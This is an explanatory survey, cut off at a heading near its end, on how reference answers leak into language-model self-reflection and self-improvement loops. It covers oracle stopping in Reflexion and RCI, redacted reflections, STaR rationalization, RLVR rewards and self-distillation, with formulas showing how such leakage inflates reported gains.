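# Gold-label leakage in language models' self-reflection and self-improvement loops, and designs that work without the labels

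## How a reference answer gets into a self-improvement loop

Since about 2022, researchers have built procedures in which a large language model answers a question, comments on its own answer and then answers again. The comment is called self-reflection. Some of these procedures also train the model on what it wrote, so that later answers improve without further reflection. These procedures are appealing because a model that could find and fix its own mistakes could keep improving where nobody is available to mark its work.

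Researchers test whether such a loop helps by running it on datasets that record a correct answer, called the reference answer or gold label, for every problem. Marking the final output against this answer does no harm. But if the answer also steers the loop, the reported improvement comes partly from the answer key, which someone using the model doesn't have. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of an answer key as normal for a deployed system, which must decide what to trust before anyone knows whether it was right. Answers to hard problems can be missing in research too, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) notes that further progress depends on more difficult datasets, for which correct answers are hard to obtain.

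### The loop on one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left if it buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 29 pencils. The reference answer is 55. The model writes that 7 × 12 is 74, subtracts 29 and answers 45. When it reviews its work, it writes that 7 × 12 is 70 + 14, or 84, and on its second attempt it answers 55.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this literature, divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback and refinement. The procedure is based on the hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. It is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information on whether its first answer was right. In work up to May 2024, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes intrinsic self-correction succeed on general tasks.

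The system can then store the lesson ("split 12 into 10 and 2 before multiplying") and add it to the prompt for later problems. The developers can also train the model on the attempt or the reflection. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) train on the explanations alone and give later attempts no stored text, so any benefit must come from the changed weights.

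The reference answer can enter this loop through the decision to retry, the text of the feedback, the filter on training data, the reward, a teacher model's context, the stored lessons, or the choice of checkpoint or prompt.

### Retries, feedback and training data

Using the reference answer only to decide whether to retry looks the most harmless. If the model answers 45 and the reference answer is 55, a program has the model try again, and the program stops once the model reaches 55. It never shows the model the reference answer. But stopping there prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and users, who have no reference answer, don't get this protection. Kamoi and colleagues class set-ups that depend on reference answers as unrealistic, including a question-answering experiment with Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes reflections between attempts.

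Feedback can reveal more than whether an answer is correct. "Your answer is wrong" gives the model one bit of information, while "The answer is 55, so explain where you went wrong" gives it the whole answer. The resulting reflection may read like insight when the model has only worked backwards from the key. *Re-ReST* (2024), a method that uses reflection to train language agents, starts from the premise that models can reflect without special training if they get ground-truth feedback, but good feedback is often hard to get at inference, when the trained model is in use.

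A filter uses the reference answer after the model has attempted the problem. The developers sample many attempts, keep those that end in 55, and train the model on them. STaR, a 2022 method, combines a filter with a hint. As Light and colleagues describe it, STaR gives the model the correct answer to a problem it failed, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and, if the reasoning reaches that answer, trains the model on the reasoning with the hint removed.

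### Rewards and teachers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high score, or reward, become more probable. An outcome reward scores a whole attempt, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A verifier is the program or model that decides whether the answer is correct, in mathematics often by comparing it with the reference answer. Training a model on a verifier's outcome rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train models to reason since the release of the model DeepSeek-R1.

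The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and judges each against the rest. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the quantity that drives the update, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

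Suppose four attempts at the pencil problem end in 55, 45, 45 and 113. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the first attempt's tokens more probable and the other attempts' tokens less probable. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the developers replace the key with the group's most common answer, as majority-vote methods do, the two attempts that ended in 45 get the reward instead.

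A single number gives little guidance for an attempt hundreds of tokens long. Distillation gives more, because a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model plays both roles, and the only difference is that the teacher is given privileged information, such as the worked solution. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher provides its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's text.

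The usual measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Over all possible next tokens v, with teacher probabilities T(v) and student probabilities S(v), it is

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. After "7 × 12 =", suppose the student gives "84" and "74" a probability of 0.5 each (treating each number as a single token), while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms, and training moves the student's probability for "84" towards 0.9. The order of the two models matters. This example puts the teacher first, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to any continuation the teacher rates as likely. If the student comes first, it can concentrate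 on one of the teacher's likely continuations and drop the rest. Reinforcement learning often uses the same measure as a penalty to keep the trained model close to a fixed earlier version.

The teacher may have reached 0.9 by multiplying more carefully or by reading "84" in the solution, and we can't tell which from the number alone. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes how the reference answer can reach the student indirectly. The student is never trained directly to produce the answer, but it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which the answer influences.

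### Memory, model selection and the score

A system that stores its past attempts has to decide which of them to imitate. Asadolahi and colleagues describe a memory entry as a question, a response and a score, where the score influences whether the system later retrieves the entry or how much it trusts it. On a benchmark, the score can come directly from the reference answer. The system then stores the attempt that ended in 45 as a failure and uses only correct attempts to help with later problems. In deployment there is no reference answer, so the score typically comes from the model's evaluation of its own response.

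Reference answers can influence prompts in a similar way. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model learns to write system prompts (standing instructions) for another. Training ranks each candidate prompt by the average task reward the second model earns when it replays the previous batch of tasks under that prompt. The answers can therefore determine which prompt ranks highest even if the prompt contains none of them.

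The last entry point is outside the loop. Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and reporting the one that scores best on the test problems uses the test answers to select it. Robert and Qader note that the founding paper of on-policy self-distillation reported the best score over checkpoints, 43.9%, on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the score at the end of training was 41.1%. The competition has only thirty questions, so a single question is worth more than three percentage points when the model answers each question once.

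Models sample their answers with some randomness, so one answer per problem is a poor measure of what a model can solve. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems without training it between tests, each time taking one answer built from the most probable tokens. Nine problems looked lost and six looked newly learned. Two better measures use k answers per problem. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over those answers, and pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The four pencil attempts above give an Avg@4 of 25% and a pass@4 of 100%.

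Average accuracy and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. In one measurement that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9 to 73.4 but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The model became more reliable on what it could already do, but lost solutions it used to find occasionally.

### What counts as leakage

The concept of leakage in machine learning is older than these loops. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not hold in the population the scientific claim is about, so it usually inflates the estimate of performance. In one of their examples, a model that predicted high blood pressure used whether a patient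 took blood-pressure drugs as an input. For a new patient, that input would either be missing or make the prediction trivial.

In a self-improvement loop, gold-label leakage occurs when information about the reference answer reaches the scored output or the training target by a route that will not exist when someone uses the model.

Ordinary supervised training on labels does not count as leakage, even though users have no labels. A model trained on thousands of labeled sums learns a way to get from the question to the answer. It can still use that method on new sums, because the answer follows from the question. There are therefore two things to ask about any piece of information in a loop. Will it be available when the model is in use? If not, could the model reconstruct it from what it will have?

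Robert and Qader take the reconstruction test from robotics. In one driving experiment, a first agent learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent, with only a camera, learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera image contained the layout information that the first agent had used. By contrast, a teacher given the answer "55" can favour writing 55 immediately, before the student has done any of the multiplication that would justify it. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the same concern, that information specific to one problem may not transfer reliably to a student that lacks it in use. Applying the test requires judgement. For example, an error message from a program passes if users will also run the program, but not if the message is available only in the laboratory.

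By this standard, stopping the loop when a test answer matches the key is leakage, and so is using test answers to choose a checkpoint. An outcome reward on training problems is not leakage, provided the test problems are fresh and the model attempts them unaided. The resulting test score is valid, but it would be wrong to present it as improvement without labels, because the training reward depends on them.

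Xu and colleagues observe that researchers normally apply TTRL, a majority-vote method, to the unlabelled test set. This leaks no reference answers, but it is a related fault because the model is scored on the same problems it trained on.

### Three grades of doing without the answer

The term "reward-agnostic" has no settled meaning, so it does not clearly describe a loop that keeps reference answers out. In reinforcement learning theory, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) uses it for an agent that explores an environment without seeing rewards and learns the true reward afterwards. That reward comes from a limited class fixed in advance in the reward-agnostic case and may be anything in the reward-free case. In both cases the agent eventually receives the true reward, which a deployed language model cannot count on.

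Self-improvement loops can be independent of labels in three grades. The weakest requires only that the model is not shown the reference answer. RLVR meets this condition, and so does a loop that stops when the model's answer matches the reference. Because both still depend on the answer key, meeting the condition does very little to show that a loop works without labels.

In the middle grade, there is no correctness signal, meaning that nothing derived from reference answers reaches the reflection or the update rule. This is the useful sense of "reward-agnostic design", though the name is awkward because there may still be a reward. Unsupervised RLVR has one by definition. *SpeCal* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an attempt earns 1 if its answer equals a pseudo-label inferred from the model's own attempts, and the rewards are then compared within the group as in GRPO. *RESTRAIN*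 (2025), which advertises self-improvement "without gold labels", also builds its training signal from the model's own answers, but gives weight to all of them, not just the majority. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) objects that such methods, which are also called "label-free", reinforce any error on which the attempts agree, and it instead takes its reward from a model of another family.

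Asadolahi and colleagues define these terms more carefully than most. In a label-free loop, the truth is unavailable when the system writes to memory. A gold-free signal is any signal computed without the truth, and it may draw on retrieved documents or consistency checks. An answer-free signal is a gold-free signal that detects likely errors without the reference answer, such as a program crash or a database query that will not parse. A "reference-free" loop can also still have supervision. In *GUARD*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) exclude reference answers, test cases, hidden verifiers and official grading rubrics from their loop, but state that this does not mean zero supervision. The loop still has the benchmark's training tasks, the tool descriptions, the record of what the agent did, and a language model's judgements of that record.

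The strictest condition is no reward of any kind, neither a correctness signal nor a substitute score. In the comparison of methods by Light and colleagues, STaR needs no numerical reward, but it doesn't meet this condition because it needs a verdict on every answer. One variant of their own procedure comes close. It trains a software agent on explanations written without the final grader's verdict, and the agent solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the same share as when the explanations were written with the verdict. The record of each attempt still contained the results of tests the agent had run itself, and Light and colleagues suspect that these were enough to make the verdict unnecessary.

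## Stopping when the answer is right: Reflexion, RCI and the 2023 re-test

Reflexion and RCI, two methods that appeared in March 2023, reported large gains from having a language model criticise its own answers. On question-answering tasks, both used the reference answers to decide which of the model's answers it would revise, though neither showed the model the reference answers. When another group repeated the experiments later that year without using the reference answers for that decision, accuracy was lower after revision than before.

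### Two loops that consulted the key

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), mainly for operating web pages with a mouse and keyboard. The paper also tested RCI on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions. After the model answers, the program asks it to review its answer for problems, and then to improve the answer based on what it found.

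In one of their examples, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The model first gives the family's total income as $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. Its critique is that the total should include everyone, and its second answer is $45,000, which is right.

RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on all eight datasets, including from 78.35% to 85.43% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 53.15% to 68.11% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. The final version of the paper, from November 2023, states that the loop on these questions stopped once the answer matched the reference answer. It also reports that without this rule, accuracy fell from 77.95% to 72.83% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 46.06% on CommonSenseQA. Seven of the eight datasets got worse, and the eighth gained 0.39 points.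 The two sets of runs have different starting scores, so subtracting one set's results from the other's would be misleading.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which it reads before trying again. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the reference answer and returned success or failure. The agent retried only the questions it had failed, and gave up on a question after three failures in a row. On 100 questions, GPT-4 improved from 39% to 51% with a Wikipedia search tool, and from 68% to 80% when given the relevant passages directly.

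Shinn and colleagues say the agent corrects its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The text the agent read did not include that answer, but the agent also learned that its last answer was wrong, which a user who didn't know the correct answer could not have told it.

Some of the evidence for Reflexion still holds despite this objection, because some comparisons used the same stopping rule for Reflexion and the baseline. Baseline agents that retried their failed questions without reflecting solved none of them. In another test, written reflections added eight percentage points over showing the agent its previous attempt, so the reflections did contain something useful. But these comparisons only measure how much reflection helps an agent that has already been told it failed.

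### The re-test

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of loop with and without the reference answer. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 as available on 29 August 2023. GPT-3.5 answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, this time without documents. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

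The model answered the question, reviewed its answer and answered again, using prompts taken mostly from the original papers. It went through this revision at most twice. In the oracle condition, the program stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference answer, while in the intrinsic condition every answer went through both rounds.

| Model and dataset | First answer | Oracle stopping, up to two rounds | No label, one round | No label, two rounds |
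|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. The HotpotQA rows use 100 questions, so GPT-3.5's drop there is a single question. The drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so that a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards a different option.

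On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three times in four. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a correct one into a wrong one than the reverse. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model has to calculate what he spends over 30 days. It correctly answered $75, but on review it wrongly identified an error in the daily cost and changed the answer to $37.50.

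Huang and colleagues tried other review prompts on GSM8K and still found no improvement. They grant that some prompt might raise the score on a particular benchmark, but finding it would mean testing candidates on labelled examples, which brings back outside feedback. The same search could also improve the prompt for the first answer, without adding computation per question.

### What the stopping rule adds

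The inflation has a simple form. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that revision breaks. Oracle stopping sends only the wrong answers to revision, while a loop without the label revises every answer.

accuracy with oracle stopping = a + (1 − a)f

accuracy with honest revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

difference = a · h

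The difference consists entirely of correct answers that the model would have spoiled if the program had not stopped, so f does not appear in it. A reviser that replaced every answer with nonsense would score zero without the gold labels, but under oracle stopping it would keep its original accuracy.

For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the gap after two rounds is 89.7 − 41.8 = 47.9 points. Dividing by the initial accuracy of 0.758 gives an h of about 63%. On GSM8K, the gap is 9.6 points and h is about 13%. Both values of h are slight overestimates, because the oracle also prevents the second round from breaking answers that the first round fixed.

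Revision without gold labels raises accuracy only when (1 − a)f is larger than a · h, and this condition gets harder to meet as models improve. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K. Even if it had fixed every wrong answer, breaking more than 4.7% of the right ones would have lowered its score.

The derivation assumes that f is the same in both conditions. This is reasonable for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA in the re-test, because the review prompt has the same wording whether the answer is right or wrong. But Reflexion's agent learns that it has failed. A model that knows its answer is wrong can rule that answer out, which on a yes-or-no question leaves only the correct one, so f may rise. If it does, the inflation becomes a · h plus (1 − a) times the increase in f.

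How much skill does it take to do well under oracle stopping? Huang and colleagues answered this by replacing the model's revisions with random guesses. On a five-option question, a wrong first answer leaves four options. Two different guesses among those four include the right one half the time, and the label stops the loop when that happens. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, the expected accuracy is

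0.758 + 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.879

or 87.9%, against 89.7% for the model's own critiques and revisions. Put in terms of f, GPT-3.5 fixed about 57% of its wrong answers where a guesser would fix 50%. GPT-4 did worse than the guesser. It fixed 7 of the 36 questions it had got wrong, for a score of 85.5%, while guessing would have brought it to 91.0%. With four rounds the guesser reaches 100%, since it runs out of wrong options.

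GSM8K problems have no short list of options to guess from, so this exact baseline does not carry over to them. A suitable comparison is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, just as a loop that stops at the first correct answer does. Two rounds of revision allow three attempts, so an oracle-stopped score should be compared with pass@3. The original comparisons used the accuracy of a single answer instead.

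### Equal effort on both sides

Even without the label, a revision loop can look better than it is if it uses more computation than the method it is compared with. One round of self-correction takes three model calls (answer, critique, new answer), and two rounds take five. The same calls could go to self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one, with no need for a critique or a reference answer.

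Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set, whereas the earlier debate experiment had used 100 problems. Debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but did worse than voting with the same number of responses. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. They interpret debate as a roundabout way of reaching a majority and think the improvement has little to do with correcting errors.

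A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. Self-Refine, another revision method from 2023, was tested on a task in which the model writes a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that all the words had to appear, but the feedback step checked for missing words, so revision supplied an instruction that belonged in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. They then wrote a first prompt that asked for all the words, and coverage reached 81.8% in one call. Revising those texts with Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1%.

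Kamoi and colleagues class loops that depend on reference answers as unrealistic. They call a realistic method fair if it starts from the best first answer the model could have given with the information used for revision. RARR, which searches the web to revise an answer, is realistic but unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. Such an experiment can still show that the final output beats other methods, but not that revision improves on the model's best first answer.

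They argue that unrealistic experiments, including the question-answering tests of RCI and Reflexion, cannot settle any of the questions they distinguish about self-correction. That is a little too strong for Reflexion's HotpotQA test, where agents with and without written reflections retried under the same rule, so their scores can still be compared. But the HotpotQA scores should not count as evidence that the whole loop would help a user.

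### Reflection with no verdict at all

Even without the stopping rule, asking a model for a second answer can suggest that something was wrong with the first. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) designed the test in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* with this problem in mind. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, critiqued each one, then read all four answers with their critiques and gave a final answer. A control condition omitted only the critiques.

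On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, reflection raised an automatic score of similarity to reference texts from 66.8 to 72.8, while the control scored 60.7. But on HotpotQA, where the researchers marked 1,000 answers by hand, reflection lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%, while the control scored 80.8%. The controls didn't show the same changes, so the critiques themselves caused both the gain and the loss. The HotpotQA result is more reliable, because a similarity score only approximates whether an answer is true.

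Li and colleagues then asked what separates the questions that reflection helps from those it harms. They gave the model ten candidate answers per HotpotQA question and varied how many were correct by mixing in answers to slightly altered questions. Reflection helped when few candidates were correct and did harm when many were, with the turning point at about 20% correct for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. This is roughly what the a · h term predicts, because when more answers are right, reflection has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

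It would be useful to apply reflection only below the turning point, but that requires knowing how many candidates are correct, which again requires the answer key. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the number and found the estimates unsatisfactory. They suggest reflecting when the sampled answers disagree. This needs no label, but it will miss questions on which the model is consistently wrong.

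### When the feedback is real

The best defence of these loops is that many tasks offer a way to check an answer in actual use. A programmer can run the code, and an agent on a web page can see whether a form went through. Huang and colleagues count automatic tool calls and responses from an environment as reasonable feedback, and object only to using reference answers to judge the model's output.

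Much of the Reflexion paper doesn't depend on gold labels. In its programming experiments, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran them, and stopped when they passed. The benchmark's hidden tests were used only to score the final program. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. A hand-written rule triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action or had taken more than 30 steps. However, the agent could reset the simulated house before each retry, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do.

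Tests that a model writes for itself can be wrong, and the derivation extends to cover this. Suppose a share q of right answers fail the check and a share p of wrong answers pass it. The program revises only what fails, so accuracy after one revision is

a(1 − q·h) + (1 − a)(1 − p)f

With p at zero, setting q to zero gives oracle stopping, and setting q to one gives revision without any check. A real verifier is somewhere between perfect and useless, and its accuracy determines whether the loop is worth running.

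On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's unaided 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced this to the agent's own tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the agent submitted them without further revision. The tests also raised many false alarms, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed them were correct.

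The same paper includes a small experiment with a result similar to the re-test's. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% with both tests and reflections. With tests but no written reflections, it stayed at 60%. With reflections but no tests, it dropped to 52%. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell whether its program was correct and could not stop early, so it made harmful edits. The gain and the drop were only four problems each, which is weak evidence, but they fit the pattern in the much larger HotpotQA and GSM8K experiments that reflection helped when the agent had a reliable way to tell whether it needed to reflect.

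### Reasoning models

The models in the 2023 re-test are now of historical interest. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models trained to write out long working before answering. These models often pause to check a step. Nothing outside the model determines when this checking ends, so there is no oracle to remove. We still don't know whether the checking finds real mistakes.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this by planting errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered that opening, for example by turning 1.5 into 15 or a multiplication into a division. The original model continued from the altered text without being told of the change. The reference answer was used only to grade the result.

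DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems despite the planted errors, compared with 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B, which its developer does not present as a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. QwQ 32B Preview, also a reasoning model, recovered much better when it continued an opening it had written itself (66.4% solved) than when another model had written the opening (24.0%).

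DeepSeek-R1's result is good evidence that intrinsic self-correction exists, and the title of the 2023 paper no longer describes every model. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes because, as Silver and colleagues note, planted errors are probably unlike a model's own and may be easier to spot. The experiment therefore estimates f only for planted errors. It doesn't estimate h, because no model had to review a finished answer that was already right.

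Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. A valid question needed such an answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item. Three language models judged each question. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again.

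The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but this doesn't by itself show that reflection worked. The scoring worked like oracle stopping, with judges' verdicts in place of reference answers. Questions that passed stayed in the total, and only failures went back for another attempt, with the model told that they had failed. The share of valid questions therefore could not fall.

Solving for f gives a better idea of what reflection contributed. Second attempts succeeded about 27% of the time, little more than the 23% for first attempts. When the models had to invent questions from scratch, the success rates were about 13% for second attempts and 17% for first attempts. These comparisons are rough, since the sessions with the most failures supply the most second attempts. They fit Weatherhead and colleagues' preferred explanation that most of the gain came from having another chance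 to produce something valid.

The errors support that explanation. In 80.8% of the initial failures that the researchers could categorise, the model's later attempts repeated the same kind of fault, even though it had been told it had failed and had often written itself advice on how to avoid the fault. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others did. However, the judges agreed only moderately with human markers, and writing test questions is very different from solving arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-R1 can recover from a misplaced decimal point in the middle of a calculation, when the rest of the problem contradicts the error, but a new test question offers no such contradiction.

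## Explanations written with the answer in view: redacted reflections and STaR

Reflexion and RCI used the reference answer to decide which answers to revise, but the model never read it. In two other designs, the model reads the correct answer while it writes an explanation, and the researchers remove the answer afterwards. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) redacted it from the finished explanation, and *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) deleted it from the prompt before training the model on the explanation. In both cases, the explanation that remains was still written by a model that had seen the answer.

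### Eight ways to try again

Renze and Guven tested which parts of a reflection help. They gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten test sets on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law-school admission. After each wrong answer, the model received the question, its own solution and the correct answer. It explained its mistake, listed keywords for the type of error, solved the problem again, wrote instructions for solving it, and gave general advice for similar problems. A program replaced the letters and wording of the answer options in this text with "[REDACTED]", and the model tried the question again with some of the redacted text in its prompt.

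GPT-4 got 786 questions right at first and 214 wrong.

| What GPT-4 had for its second attempt | Wrong answers fixed, of 214 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retry: told only that it was wrong | 41 | 82.7% |
| Keywords | 46 | 83.2% |
| Advice | 54 | 84.0% |
| Instructions | 63 | 84.9% |
| Explanation | 90 | 87.6% |
| Solution | 139 | 92.5% |
| Composite: all of these together | 146 | 93.2% |
| Unredacted: the same with nothing blanked out | 185 | 97.1% |

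The Retry agent's 41 fixes are no better than chance, although Renze and Guven suggest that it either worked more carefully or moved on to its second most likely option. Picking at random from all the options, including the rejected one, would fix about 43 of the 214 questions if each had five options, and about 54 if each had four. The Keywords and Advice totals fall in or near the same range. Across the nine models, Retry fixed between 11% and 29% of the wrong answers. Random guessing among the other options would fix 25% with five options and 33% with four.

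Only the texts that included an explanation or a solution clearly beat guessing, and these deal most directly with the correct answer. A large part of the gain also came from one exam, the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, where redacted solutions raised GPT-4's score from 33% to 76%. That exam accounts for 43 of the 139 fixes.

### What the redaction misses

Redaction can leave enough information to recover the answer, as it does in the reflection prompt's sample question. The model must count the letters in the names of Iowa State University's home city and state, then multiply the two numbers. The options are 16, 20, 24 and 32. In the sample solution, "Ames" and "Iowa" each have four letters, and the product of 4*4 is 16. The program removes the answer from the last line, leaving "The product of 4*4 is [REDACTED]", but a reader can still recover it by multiplying.

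Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions leak information about the correct answer indirectly. They take the gap between the redacted and unredacted scores as evidence that they removed the direct leaks. That is reasonable, but for GPT-4 the gap between Composite and Unredacted is only 39 questions. The larger gap, 105 questions between Retry and Composite, combines the effects of useful reflection and indirect leakage. Separating them would have required an agent that wrote its reflection knowing only that it had failed.

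The pattern is less clear in the other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3% with Retry, 81.5% with Composite and 97.2% with the unredacted text, so its redacted reflections helped it barely more than being told its answer was wrong. Perhaps the find-and-replace removed more of its reasoning. Renze and Guven report that it often removed harmless text too.

### A test that could only find improvement

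To save money, Renze and Guven had the agents retry only the questions they had answered incorrectly. This is another case of oracle stopping, so no correct answer could become incorrect.

They report that every kind of reflection improved every model, with p below 0.001 each time. They used the McNemar test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. If b questions went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, the test statistic is

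χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If retrying made no difference overall, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic should be small. But here c is always zero, as Renze and Guven note themselves, so the formula becomes

χ² = b² / b = b

The statistic equals the number of fixed questions, including lucky guesses. The p-value drops below 0.001 when the statistic passes 10.83, so 11 fixes in 1,000 questions are enough. The published statistics include a correction, (b − 1)²/b, which raises the requirement to 13. A program that guessed at random and fixed 43 questions would pass easily. Because the design ruled out losses, the hypothesis that fixes and losses balance out was false before anyone ran the experiment.

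If the Retry agent also retried the 786 questions GPT-4 had answered correctly, and changed more than 41 of those answers (5.2%) to wrong ones, it would finish below its starting score. In the 2023 re-test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 lost roughly 7% of its right answers on CommonsenseQA over two rounds of revision. The prompts and questions were different, but a loss of this size would erase the Retry agent's gain. The other agents can't be run without the labels, because their reflections require the correct answer, and someone who could supply it wouldn't need a second attempt.

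### STaR: training on hinted explanations

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) uses the correct answer to produce training data. Zelikman and colleagues had large datasets of questions and answers, but few rationales, which are written explanations of how to get from one to the other. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and each round of training went as follows.

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
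2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the reference answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

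Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. Without it, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, and it stops improving when it can't solve any new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored 68.8% without the hinted step and 72.5% with it. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to answer without rationales, and GPT-3, which is thirty times larger, scored 73.0% with the same kind of training. On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. That difference is about eight test questions, and it's hard to credit to the hints because hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training problems and the run that used them trained for ten more rounds. Hints made a bigger difference to addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to master each length of number before it made progress on the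 next.

The model had no hints on the test questions, so these scores measure what it could do without them. But in the third step, the reference answer influences the reasoning the model learns to imitate, and some of that reasoning may make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

### Right answers for bad reasons

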